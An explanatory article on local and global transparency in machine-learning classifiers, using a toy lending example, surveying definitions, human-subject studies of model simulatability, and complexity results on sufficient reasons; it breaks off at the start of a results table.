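# Local and global transparency in machine-learning classifiers

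## What local and global transparency mean

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into a fixed set of classes. For example, a spam filter sorts messages into spam and everything else, and a bank's credit model sorts loan applicants into likely repayers and likely defaulters. In machine learning, an algorithm works out the sorting rule from past cases with known outcomes, rather than a person writing it by hand. This step is called training, and it produces the model.

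A hypothetical lender recorded the income and debt of its eight past borrowers on scales from 0 to 10 and knows how each loan ended.

| Borrower | Income | Debt | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | Repaid |
| B | 7 | 4 | Repaid |
| C | 6 | 1 | Repaid |
| D | 4 | 2 | Repaid |
| E | 5 | 7 | Defaulted |
| F | 3 | 6 | Defaulted |
| G | 2 | 3 | Defaulted |
| H | 7 | 8 | Defaulted |

Every row is an instance, a single case with its values. Income and debt are the features, the measured properties of a case, and the outcome is the label. Burkart and Huber (2020), in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning*, write the model as a function h that takes the feature values of a case and returns a label. A new applicant, X, has an income of 6 and a debt of 4, so the lender wants to know h(6, 4). Learning algorithms can turn the same eight rows into very different functions.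 One algorithm produces two weights and a threshold, another produces a few if-then rules, and a third keeps the table and a way to measure how far X is from each row.

*What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) distinguishes a local approach to transparency, which explains why a model gave a particular answer, from a global approach, which describes how the model works regardless of individuals. The paper illustrates the local approach with a rejected loan application. Whatever type of model the lender uses, the applicant will want to know why it gave that answer. The lender's auditor will want to know how the model treats applicants in general, including those who have not applied yet.

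A model is locally transparent if a person can follow how it reached a particular prediction, using the model's own working. It is globally transparent if a person can survey the whole model and say how it treats any input. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) made nearly the same distinction in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*. They called a model globally interpretable when people can follow the reasoning that leads to all its possible outcomes, and locally interpretable when people can understand only the reasons for a specific decision.

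Global transparency implies local transparency, because someone who can say how a model treats any input can say how it treats a particular input X. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021), a survey for practitioners, calls this point straightforward. The reverse does not hold. As the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) observes, an explanation of why one loan was refused gives no understanding of the system as a whole. The survey suggests working up from single instances to groups of instances and then to the whole model. This is feasible with two features, since there are only 121 possible applicants with whole-number incomes and debts. With twenty such features there are more than 10²⁰, too many to examine one at a time.

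"Transparency" also commonly means disclosure. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), an interview study of organisations that use these methods, applies the word to documenting the training procedure and releasing the code. In the sense used here, a lender's model that fits on an index card would be transparent even if the lender kept it secret, whereas publishing every line of a model that no one can follow would not make it transparent.

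### Lipton's three levels

Much of the vocabulary goes back to Zachary Lipton's 2016 essay *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. Lipton complained that authors called their models interpretable without saying what they meant. He split transparency into three notions, according to what a person is supposed to understand.

Simulatability concerns the entire model. A person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation behind the prediction in reasonable time. This fits the common view that a linear model with few non-zero weights is easier to interpret than one with many.

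Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation in a model has its own intuitive explanation. A node in a decision tree might correspond to "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150", and a weight in a linear model might represent the strength of the association between a feature and the label. Lipton warns against trusting such explanations too much. In a model of flu risk, for example, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the other features include old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

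Algorithmic transparency concerns the learning algorithm. For linear models, one can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, even on unseen data. Modern deep learning has no such guarantee. This third notion does not cover whether anyone can read the trained model.

Lipton also notes that a model's size and the work needed for one prediction don't always increase together, so there may be two kinds of simulatability, one for each. This distinction bears more directly on local and global transparency than the three levels do. His example is a decision tree, which classifies a case by a series of yes-or-no tests leading from the root to a leaf that holds the answer. A full tree with ten tests on every path has 1,024 leaves and 2,047 nodes, too many to hold in mind, but a person can check the ten tests behind one prediction. Local transparency depends on the work per prediction,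 and global transparency depends on the size of the model.

Lipton concedes that what counts as a "reasonable" amount of work is subjective, but he argues that human cognition is so limited that people can disagree about it by only a few orders of magnitude. Therefore, no family of models is inherently transparent. A linear model with thousands of features, an unwieldy rule list or a very deep tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

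Later papers have kept Lipton's three terms more often than his definitions. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta et al., 2019) treats the levels as nested, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This is false under Lipton's definitions, because a network of three neurons is easy to simulate by hand, but its training may not be guaranteed to reach a unique solution. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) uses algorithmic transparency to mean that a user understands the procedure by which the model generates its output. Its example is k-nearest neighbours, which assigns a case the most common class among the k most similar stored cases. This classifier would also be algorithmically transparent in Lipton's sense, but almost trivially, because training it consists of storing the data.

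*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), which compares sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets, still uses the terms loosely. It assigns each method one main level: logistic regression is decomposable, decision trees are simulatable, and k-nearest neighbours is algorithmically transparent. This is harmless for sorting methods, but as a claim about models it omits what Barredo Arrieta and colleagues got right, that the level depends on the particular model. In their account, a small tree is simulatable, a larger one is only decomposable, and k-nearest neighbours drops a level when k is very high or the distance measure is too complex.

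### Whole models, parts and predictions

In the *Methods Overview* chapter of his online textbook on interpretable machine learning, Christoph Molnar classifies models by whether the entire model, parts of it, or its individual predictions are interpretable. He would reserve "entirely interpretable", "if at all", for the simplest models, such as very sparse linear regressions or very short trees. A model that is too complex to interpret as a whole can still have readable parts, such as one weight among hundreds or one rule in a huge list. His example of interpretable predictions is a nearest-neighbour classifier for images, where showing the k most similar images fully explains a prediction.

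In an older edition of the book, Molnar is more skeptical that people can understand a whole model. He argues in the chapter *Scope of Interpretability* that nobody can really imagine a linear model with five features, since that would mean picturing a flat boundary in five-dimensional space. This standard is too strict, because a person who knows the five weights can say, for example, that more debt always lowers the score, and by how much, without picturing anything. Global transparency requires being able to say how the model treats any input, and a short formula makes that possible.

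People who say they understand a whole linear model have usually read its weights one by one, but a weight can only be interpreted in light of the other features in the model. Molnar imagines a model of house prices in which the number of rooms has a negative weight. This can make sense because the model also includes floor area, and between two flats of equal size, the one with fewer, larger rooms may fetch more.

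Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, turn the same worry into a formal test. Suppose someone has explained how a medical model turns age into one risk factor and blood pressure into another. We still wouldn't know whether the model adds the two, multiplies them or lets them interact. They require a verified claim about every part of the model and another about every place where parts combine. They offer this as a sufficient condition for calling a model explainable because, they argue, the usual test for whole models had been "we know it when we see it". Their test also shows why Molnar's middle scope falls short of global transparency. Readable parts make a readable whole only if the rule for combining them is readable too. In a linear model that rule is addition, which helps explain why linear models have a good reputation for transparency.

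### Local size and global size

If transparency depends on how much a person has to take in, one can try to measure that amount. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues, 2025) gives a local and a global measure for each of three families of model.

| Family | Local size | Global size |
|---|---|---|
| Feature-based, such as linear models | Number of coefficients that influence the prediction | Number and magnitude of all coefficients, plus any non-linear terms and interactions |
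| Rule-based, including trees | Number of conditions in the rule that applies, or on the path from root to leaf | Number of rules, and the depth and branching of the rule set or tree |
| Instance-based, such as k-nearest neighbours | Number of neighbours retrieved | Number of stored instances, and the cost of comparing them |

For linear models the basic count is the number of non-zero weights. (The formula printed in the paper subtracts that count from the number of features and so yields the zero weights; the surrounding text makes the intention clear.)

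On the lender's data, a three-nearest-neighbour classifier has a local size of 3 and a global size of 8. If the lender had data on a million past borrowers, the local size would still be 3, but the global size would be a million. A linear model on income and debt has two weights, and both affect every applicant whose income and debt are above zero, so its local and global sizes are both 2. With forty features, both would be about forty. Because the two sizes rise together in linear models, separate terms are needed mostly for trees, rules and neighbour methods, where the gap between them can grow without limit.

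Researchers have not always kept the two counts separate. *Rule Generation for Classification* (2021) criticises work on rule learning because it tends to minimise the total number of rules and assume that this is enough. A rejected loan applicant needs the rules that cover her own case, preferably ones that point to something she could change, so the average number of rules per case is a better measure for her than the total.

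These counts are rough proxies. Three neighbours and three conditions both count as 3, but comparing X with three whole people is a different task from checking three thresholds. Billa and colleagues decline to rank models of different kinds by interpretability for this reason. The length of a path also doesn't show whether the prediction needed every condition on it. A sufficient reason, which is a set of features whose values fix the prediction whatever the other features are, can be shorter. The 2018 survey by Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues found that the works it covered had counted nodes and rules, and that none had measured how long people take to understand an explanation. Only experiments with users can show whether smaller models are easier to follow.

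### Inputs that people can understand

A count of parts is useful only if the reader understands what the parts mean. Lipton's decomposability excludes models with anonymous or heavily engineered features, and Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022), in *The Need for Interpretable Features*, report from their experience building applications that models "are only as interpretable as their features". Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues describe a minimal interpretable unit, the smallest piece of the input that a person can reason with. That unit is usually a single feature in a table of borrowers, but a single pixel in a photograph is too small, so someone has to group pixels into shapes or objects first.

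Features can easily lose their meaning. Suppose an engineer replaces income and debt in the lender's data with two new features, u = 0.6 × income + 0.8 × debt and v = 0.8 × income − 0.6 × debt. Applicant X, formerly (6, 4), becomes (6.8, 2.4). The new features keep all the information, and any straight line that separated repayers from defaulters before has an exact counterpart now. But if the model's rule were "refuse if v is below 1", X could simulate the model in a second by checking that one condition and still not understand it, because v means nothing to X.

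### The fuzzy granular classifier and its rivals

*Fuzzy granular approximation classifier* (Palangetić, Cornelis and colleagues, 2022) defines a model as globally transparent if people can explain and understand it as a whole, and locally transparent if they can comprehend its individual predictions separately. The paper's own classifier is "fuzzy", meaning that a case belongs to a class to some degree between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the degrees of past cases so that similar cases do not contradict each other. For a new case, the classifier identifies one stored case as the strongest argument for membership in the class and another as the strongest argument against, each with a numerical strength. In the paper's example of film recommendations, the user would see one film that supports the suggestion and one that counts against it. Palangetić and colleagues therefore call the classifier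 fully locally transparent.

They also grant local transparency to three older methods, with a reservation about each. With k-nearest neighbours, a person can identify the stored cases behind a prediction, but transparency declines as k grows because it becomes hard to see how so many cases produced the answer. With a decision tree, a person can read the rule that applied. The full set of rules may also give global transparency if it is small, and they suggest fewer than about ten. Learning vector quantization learns a few artificial points, or prototypes, for each class and assigns a new case to the class of the nearest one. A person can identify that prototype, but it need not be a real case, so it loses its meaning once engineers have transformed the features, while a stored borrower can still be recognized as a real person.

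Palangetić and colleagues regard neighbour methods as barely transparent when k is above 5, but on most of their 18 public datasets these methods scored best with k above 5. On the German credit data, k-nearest neighbours reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each class) of 0.685 with no limit on k, and 0.640 with k held to 5 or less. The fuzzy classifier scored highest on 13 of the 18 datasets when the neighbour methods were held to that limit. Without the limit, k-nearest neighbours had a better average rank than the fuzzy classifier, though the difference was not statistically significant. Requiring local transparency, at least of this kind, can reduce accuracy to some extent.

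Transforming features causes a serious loss of transparency only where nobody can undo the transformation. With the engineered features u and v above, for example, a prototype at u = 5, v = 3 converts back to an income of 5.4 and a debt of 2.2. Uninterpretable features can also make explanations based on stored cases less transparent. The lender can always show X the record of the neighbour, borrower B, but if the model measured similarity on features that X cannot interpret, X will not know why B counted as near.

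Palangetić and colleagues also leave linear models out of the comparison because, they say, people in practice interpret them globally. That is a habit of users, and a linear model can also be explained locally. Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues do this by multiplying each weight by the applicant's value for that feature. The products are the contributions that make up the score.

### Transparency and post-hoc explanation

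A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model that a separate method produces afterwards, and it may not match how the model works. Lipton distinguishes transparency, which concerns how the model works, from post-hoc explanation, which concerns what else we can learn from it. The best-known post-hoc method, LIME, takes one prediction of an opaque model, queries the model on similar inputs and fits a small linear model to the outputs. This approach can be reasonable because, as Molnar points out, the price of a flat may depend on its size in a complicated way overall and still follow nearly a straight line around 100 square metres. Post-hoc explanation is attractive because the lender can keep whichever model predicts best and explain it later.

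Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that any explanation simpler than its model must be wrong somewhere. If an explanation matched the model completely, it would equal the model, and the original would be unnecessary. An explanation can also predict well while misdescribing how the model works. Rudin considers a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in her data. An explanation that cited race could reproduce most of the predictions, even though the model doesn't use race.

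One can measure the mismatch by running a post-hoc method on a model that is already transparent. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) did so with a medical model whose exact feature importances can be read off directly. LIME's ranking agreed only moderately with the true one (a rank correlation of about 0.63, where 1 is perfect), and more computation did not help. The overlap between LIME's ten strongest features and the real ten was 0.45 on the Jaccard index, or about six right out of ten. KernelSHAP, a rival method, did better, reaching 0.87 with 500 samples. The test is somewhat hard on LIME because it required a global ranking, while LIME is designed to explain single predictions.

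An opaque model has no such answer to check against, and researchers disagree about what to use instead. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) starts from the existence of several competing criteria for whether an explanation is faithful to its model, so anyone who needs a faithful explanation must first choose among them. Lipton worries that developers will tune explanations to please their audience and end up with plausible stories.

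The border between transparency and post-hoc explanation is not sharp, as Lipton acknowledged in the 2016 version of his essay. In Molnar's example, subtracting the average over the data from each contribution in a linear regression gives Shapley values, which most people class as post-hoc. Whatever they are called, these values follow exactly from the calculation that produced the prediction, and that is what matters. LIME's weights come from a second model, and X would have to trust that it resembles the first.

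## Testing people on single predictions and on whole models

Experiments that check whether people can follow a model are rare. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which 128, or 0.7%, tested their method on people. They searched titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user evaluation", so they probably missed some studies, but even ten times as many would be only 7%. Some papers skipped the test because their model was supposedly explainable by design, though that claim itself needed testing. Some of those that did test people asked them little more than whether they found the method explainable.

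A better test has right and wrong answers. Suppose the lender's model approves an applicant whenever income is greater than debt, a rule that fits all eight past borrowers. In forward simulation, a tester asks people what the model decides for X, who has an income of 6 and a debt of 4. In counterfactual tasks, the tester asks whether the decision would change if X's debt rose to 7, or asks for a change that would turn the approval into a refusal. All of these tasks concern one applicant, so they test local transparency.

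To test global transparency, the tester could ask people which applicants the model refuses, where it makes mistakes, or whether it always agrees with a second model. Suppose the second model approves anyone with an income of at least 4 and a debt of at most 5. It also fits the eight borrowers and approves X, but it approves an applicant with an income of 4 and a debt of 5, whom the first model refuses. Someone could correctly predict the first model's decisions for all nine people and still not know that the models differ.

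### Running three models by hand

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, had 1,000 online recruits run a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network by hand. Logistic regression is a linear model that converts its weighted sum into a number between 0 and 1. A neural network computes several weighted sums and feeds the results into further sums.

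The tree looked like a flowchart. For the logistic regression, participants filled in a worksheet by multiplying each input by its weight, adding up the results and putting the total into a formula, which they could paste into Google. A result above 0.5 meant yes. The neural network was presented as similar worksheets, with one page for each layer. The features were labelled only with letters and the data were artificial, so participants could not rely on prior knowledge.

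Participants then had to say what the same model would output after a small change to one feature, for example if a went from −85 to −89. They could see their earlier working but had no blanks for redoing it. Slack and colleagues balanced the inputs so that guessing would be right half the time on either task. They analysed the 930 people who passed an addition question and said they had really tried.

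| Model | Ran the model correctly | Predicted the effect of the change | Got both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

Slack and colleagues call a model locally interpretable if people can do both tasks. They concluded that trees and logistic regression qualify and neural networks do not, because people scored significantly better than 50% on both tasks with every model except the network, where they did so only on running the model. Scores for running the model were not significantly higher with logistic regression than with the network, perhaps because the worksheets were so similar.

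Guessing alone would give a score of about 50%, so scoring above that is only weak evidence of understanding. If everyone who didn't know the answer guessed, a score of 64% would mean that only about 27% of participants knew how to run the logistic regression. The same calculation gives 54% for the tree and 20% for the network. Fewer than half of the participants got both answers right for logistic regression. The study gives good evidence that the tree was the easiest of the three to follow, but much weaker evidence that people can follow a logistic regression.

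Slack and colleagues also wanted a measure of difficulty that would apply to any type of model, so they counted the operations a computer performs to run the model on a given input. In a tree, each test takes three operations (fetching a value, checking whether this is a leaf, and choosing a branch), and the leaf takes two more. A prediction that needs d tests therefore takes 3d + 2 operations, or 17 for five tests and 32 for ten. The operation count is a kind of local size because it can differ between inputs to the same tree, although a logistic regression has the same count for every input.

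Participants took longer as the number of operations rose for all three models, but accuracy clearly fell only for trees. The counts for logistic regression and neural networks covered narrower ranges that did not overlap, so the effect of the count is hard to separate from that of the model type. Participants consistently failed on the largest networks, which needed more than about 100 operations, and some spent over half an hour on a network. No tree or regression in the study needed that many operations, so the failures could be due to the number of operations or to something about networks.

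The models had only two to five features. Slack and colleagues had planned to include a dataset with ten, but dropped it when pilot participants took too long. A real lender's model may use dozens of features, and their meanings can help or mislead the reader. The study also left out nearest-neighbour models. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) later had 98 people judge whether an image classifier was right by looking at the image and its three nearest neighbours, but it compared two ways of choosing neighbours and did not test trees or weights.

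### Is hand calculation understanding?

One objection is that someone can fill in a worksheet correctly without understanding what the model does. In this study, feature a did not stand for anything. Slack and colleagues admit that the tasks are artificial, but reply that the tasks set a lower bound. If people cannot run a model or predict the effect of a small change, it should not be called locally interpretable. They also argue that the tasks have practical uses. A defence attorney whose client has received a computed risk score may want to check the calculation and argue about how much the score would change if some detail were different.

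This is a good reply when participants fail the test, but it does not support the positive verdict on trees and logistic regression, because people can pass a minimum test without understanding the model. The second task provides some evidence of understanding, since participants answered it much faster than the first. Slack and colleagues take this as a sign that participants were reasoning about the change instead of running the whole model again.

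The lower bound may also be too strict, since a person who gets the arithmetic wrong and fails the worksheet might still have a fair idea of how the model works and be able to predict its output. Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, asked 24 students to think aloud while using a table of weights. Some multiplied and added roughly, while others took a shortcut and considered only whether each feature raised or lowered the score and whether its value looked high or low. Rawshan and colleagues then built a computer simulation of these strategies and fitted it to the answers of a larger group. On wine data, the shortcut was right 73% of the time and the rough arithmetic 48%. On mushroom data, which involved smaller numbers, the shortcut was right 53% of the time and the arithmetic 63%.

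### What makes a rule set slow to read

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested one type of model, the rule set, and varied its complexity. A rule set is a collection of if-then lines in which the reader looks for the line that fits the case. The rules described which foods or medicines suited various aliens, again to keep prior knowledge from helping participants. Participants had to choose a recommendation that followed the rules, check a given recommendation, or say whether changing one fact about the alien would change whether the recommendation was correct.

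Each extra line added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly, and each extra term in a line's conclusion added about two. Each new concept, a combination of conditions that the rules defined and then used elsewhere, added about six seconds. People were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out the combination every time instead of naming it. Repeating a condition in several lines had no significant effect.

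None of these kinds of complexity significantly affected accuracy, probably because Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed. The researchers also excluded everyone who failed the practice questions, which left 367 of the 900 recruits, so the results describe people who could already read a rule set.

The number of lines, which measures a rule set's global size, had a small effect because readers can skip the lines that don't apply. This supports the idea that local transparency depends on the work needed for each prediction. The experiment cannot show whether ten lines are harder to take in as a whole than two, because every question was about a particular alien.

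### Seeing a model and catching its mistakes

A lender would also like its staff to notice when the model is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether seeing the model helps people do this, in four experiments with 3,800 people in total. The model was a linear regression that predicted apartment prices in New York, so its output was a number, not a class. Some participants saw the weights and others saw only the predictions. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Both versions gave the same rounded prediction for almost every apartment, so any difference between the groups had to come from how the model was presented.

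People who saw the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict. People who saw all eight weights were the worst, worse even than those who saw no weights. Eight weights is not many for a linear model, so this result casts doubt on the assumption that printing the weights makes a model transparent.

Seeing a model's weights did not help people catch its mistake in any of four experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues. They invented a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom and priced the apartment far too high. In the first two experiments, people who could see the weights corrected this price less than people who could not. The difference disappeared in the third experiment, where participants wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model. It returned in the fourth, except among participants who were warned that the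 apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the numbers on the screen distracted people from how unusual the apartment was.

However, the researchers had used the weights to see that the model would overvalue bathrooms, and they designed the apartment accordingly. They were asking how the model behaves in general, while the participants were pricing one apartment after another. A flaw in a transparent model can be easy to find and still go unnoticed by people who aren't looking for it.

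### Trees and weights in recent studies

In their main experiment, Rawshan and colleagues gave 340 people a small decision tree, a table of weights or a mixture of the two, and asked them to predict how a neural network would classify wines or mushrooms. The tree and the weights were post-hoc approximations that matched the network on 90% of the cases shown, so the study tests how well people use these two formats rather than how well they follow a transparent model.

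On some trials, participants had to work from memory. With the tree in view, they were right 79% of the time on mushrooms and 75% on wine, but without it their accuracy fell to 64% on both. Hiding the weights made no significant difference. From memory, people did better on wine with weights (72%) than with a tree. On mushrooms, where the relationships were less linear, people were right 79% of the time with a visible tree and 66% with visible weights. Increasing the number of weights from three to six, or deepening the tree from two tests to three, had no significant effect.

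Slack and colleagues found a clear advantage for trees, but in Rawshan and colleagues' study, whether trees did better depended on the data and on whether people could see the explanation. The tasks may explain the difference, since Slack and colleagues' worksheet required exact arithmetic and Rawshan and colleagues allowed rough judgement. Rawshan and colleagues' result also suggests that people can remember a few weights and apply them to any case, which is close to global transparency, but that most people need to see a tree to use it.

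Counterfactual tasks were harder for everyone. When participants had to change one feature of a wine to flip the AI's answer, they succeeded 44% of the time with weights and 27% with a tree. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025), a study of systems that recommend things to groups, found that such questions took nearly two minutes, about twice as long as forward simulation. One likely reason is that people have to run the model several times to find a change that works.

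Questions can also be too easy to reveal differences between models. In *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026), participants saw loan and fraud models in four readable forms and had to say how a given condition affected the prediction. For every form, between 92% and 100% of the answers were correct. The forms differed mainly in popularity. Finance and risk professionals most often preferred a "directional" rule, while AI researchers preferred versions that add up points. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (2024) set a harder task, asking people to estimate both the size and direction of a change in the output.

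Testing on single cases remains common. In *ReShap* (2026), 50 people looked at a decision tree that plays the video game Ms. Pac-Man and worked out its next move in four situations. Some researchers now use language models in place of human participants because human studies are hard to run on a large scale. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these models can get the answer without using the explanation. When that happens, their success is little evidence that a loan applicant could follow the explanation.

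### Questions about the whole model

Some older experiments included questions about whole models. In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011), Huysmans and colleagues had business students classify cases, check statements against a model and judge whether two models were equivalent. The students were more accurate, faster and more confident with decision tables, which list combinations of conditions with their outcomes, than with trees or rules.

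Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, used trees with up to 11 leaves that sorted animals into classes such as birds and mammals. Participants classified 97.6% of the animals correctly. When they checked a general statement, such as that amphibians have a backbone and do not breathe, they were right 96.0% of the time. This fell to 87.7% when they had to say which features would have to change to put an animal in a different class. The hardest task was finding an unusual property of a class, such as that some birds cannot fly. Participants got 72.8% of these answers right, with data-mining experts at 89% and students at 64%. Unlike classifying a single animal, this task requires comparing different parts of the tree.

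The best predictor of a question's difficulty was the depth of the deepest leaf needed to answer it. This fits the distinction between local and global size, since a large tree can be easy to use for one question and hard for another.

Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues tested whole-model understanding more directly in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026). Their model predicted bicycle rentals by adding up one contribution per feature, and participants could see each contribution as a curve. Kruschel and colleagues deliberately trained the model on too little data, so some curves were implausible, such as one with demand rising in strong wind. The 42 participants knew that the model was imperfect and practised on 16 cases with feedback. Their later predictions had an average error of 99 rentals, compared with 121 for the model's. But they answered only 48% of the questions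 about the model's behaviour correctly, where guessing would give 20%, and 33% of the time they correctly identified the region where it went wrong, against 17% for guessing. This is a small preliminary study, but it suggests that people can learn to improve on a model's predictions while knowing rather little about the model.

Describing a model is harder than recognising a correct description of it. In *INSIGHTS* (2026), 103 people used summaries made of examples to pick the correct description of a model's behaviour. They were right 77% or 68% of the time, depending on how the researchers had chosen the examples, compared with 33% for guessing. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) asked participants to state an AI's decision rule in their own words. Even with fully correct explanations, only 14 of 51 managed it, and 12 of those 14 also predicted at least 80% of the AI's outputs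 correctly. The task may underestimate people's understanding, since it is hard to put a rule about unfamiliar data into a few sentences. However, the scoring was lenient and could accept a brief mention of "peaks".

*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) tested a different skill by having people choose the more accurate of two models from explanations of them. The number of features in the explanation did not detectably affect their success. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had found that people simulate a visible model better when it has fewer features. Reducing the number of features can therefore help people simulate a model without helping them judge which of two models is more accurate.

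Showing people the whole model does not always help either. In *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree* (2023), people made more mistakes about which features mattered after a global explanation than after a local one. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that studies disagree on whether to add global explanations. These explanations tended to help when people had to judge a prediction from data, such as a person's risk of reoffending, but just added work when people could check the answer by reading a text.

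People who aren't given a global explanation may make up their own. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) cites earlier findings that users draw conclusions about the whole model from explanations of single cases, and it also examines the reverse mistake. The lender's second model requires an income of at least 4 and a debt of at most 5. An applicant with an income of 8 and a debt of 6 would be told, correctly, that she was refused because of her debt. She might conclude that only debt matters, although the model would also refuse someone with an income of 3 and no debt. A test on single predictions would reveal her mistake only if it included an applicant like that.

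## How hard explanations are to compute

Another way to judge transparency is by how much computation it takes to explain a model's predictions exactly. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) proposed that one family of models is more interpretable than another, for a given question, if answering the question for that family is in an easier class of computing problems. They wanted to know whether common beliefs, such as that linear models are more interpretable than neural networks, have a mathematical counterpart. This approach needs no human participants, and its results cover models of any size.

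### Sufficient reasons

A main question in this research is which features are enough to guarantee a prediction. The lender's second model requires an income of at least 4 and a debt of at most 5. It would refuse an applicant with a debt of 6 at any income, so her debt alone is a sufficient reason for the refusal. The model approves X, who has an income of 6 and a debt of 4, but neither feature is enough by itself, because the model would refuse X if the income were below 4 or the debt above 5.

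To state this exactly, let S be a set of features, and write (xₛ; z) for the instance that takes the features in S from x and all the others from z. Then S is a local sufficient reason for the prediction f(x) if

f(xₛ; z) = f(x) for every instance z.

Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, call S a global sufficient reason if it is a local sufficient reason for every instance:

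f(xₛ; z) = f(x) for all instances x and z.

The values of the features in a global reason therefore determine every prediction, whatever values the other features take. The set of all features is always a global reason, so the interesting ones are the minimal ones, which stop being sufficient if any feature is removed.

Most of the theory assumes yes/no features, which take the value 1 or 0. Suppose a linear model outputs yes when 3a + 2b + c is at least 4. At the instance (1, 1, 1) the total is 6, so the output is yes. A set of features is sufficient here if the total is still at least 4 when those features stay at 1 and the others are set to 0, which gives the lowest total possible with those features fixed.

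| Features kept at 1 | Lowest possible total | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | No |
| b and c | 3 | No |
| a and c | 4 | Yes |
| a and b | 5 | Yes |

This instance has two minimal sufficient reasons, {a, b} and {a, c}, but the only global sufficient reason is the full set {a, b, c}. At (1, 0, 0) the total is 3, and switching on either b or c changes the output from no to yes, so a global reason must include both. It must also include a, because the model outputs no at (0, 1, 1) and yes at (1, 1, 1).

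If the rule is instead "4a + 4b + c is at least 4", a and b together contribute 0, 4 or 8. Setting c to 1 raises these totals to 1, 5 or 9, which never moves them across the threshold. So c has no influence on the output, although someone reading the weights would think it has a small one. The minimal global reason is {a, b}, and the model outputs yes whenever a or b is 1.

### One global reason, many local ones

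Bassan and colleagues prove that every model has exactly one minimal global sufficient reason, which consists of the features that can change the prediction on their own in at least one instance. Any global sufficient reason must contain every such feature, because otherwise two instances could match on the whole set and still get different predictions. No other features are needed, because if none of them can ever change a prediction on its own, changing them one at a time leaves the prediction the same at every step.

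A single prediction can have far more minimal sufficient reasons than the model has features. For example, suppose a model with 20 binary features outputs yes when at least 10 of them are 1. When all 20 are 1, any 10 features form a minimal sufficient reason, so the prediction has 184,756 such reasons. For n features, the number can grow about as fast as 2ⁿ/√n.

Bassan and colleagues also link the two kinds of reason. A local contrastive reason is a set of features that, when changed, can flip the prediction for a particular instance. A global sufficient reason must share a feature with every contrastive reason of every instance, since otherwise a prediction could flip without any change to the features in the set. Similarly, a set that can flip every prediction must share a feature with every local sufficient reason. In the first example, {a, b} can flip every prediction.

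To illustrate the link, the paper uses a hypothetical model whose contrastive reasons are {1, 2}, {2, 3, 4} and {4, 5, 6}, and gives {2, 4} as the smallest set that shares a feature with each. No real model could produce this example. If changing features 1 and 2 together flips a prediction, then changing them one after the other must flip it at one of the two steps, so one of them is a contrastive reason by itself for some instance. The minimal global reason is the set of these single features.

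This kind of global reason identifies which features matter but not how they affect the decision. The lender's two rules, "income greater than debt" and "income at least 4 and debt at most 5", both have the global reason {income, debt}, although they give different decisions for some applicants. A model that reversed every decision would also have the same global reason. Knowing the global reason is therefore far from enough for global transparency, but it is useful for narrower purposes, such as proving that gender never affects a decision.

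### Linear models, trees and networks

A problem is in polynomial time, or P, if some algorithm solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size n, such as n² or n³. A yes-or-no question is in NP if every yes answer has a proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, and in coNP if every no answer does. The second level of the polynomial hierarchy contains questions that would be in NP or coNP if the checking algorithm could get the answer to any NP question in one step.

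For example, deciding whether a feature never affects the prediction is a coNP problem for the models here, because a single instance where the feature changes the prediction proves that it does. A problem is complete for a class if it is among the hardest in that class. Most computer scientists believe that NP-complete and coNP-complete problems need more than polynomial time, though nobody has proved it, and the known algorithms for them can take exponential time.

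The table below lists the results Bassan and colleagues collected. Every entry other than P means the problem is complete for that class. The last row uses #P, the counting version of NP, which researchers believe is harder than the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

| Question | Linear, local | Linear, global | Tree, local | Tree, global | Network, local | Network, global |
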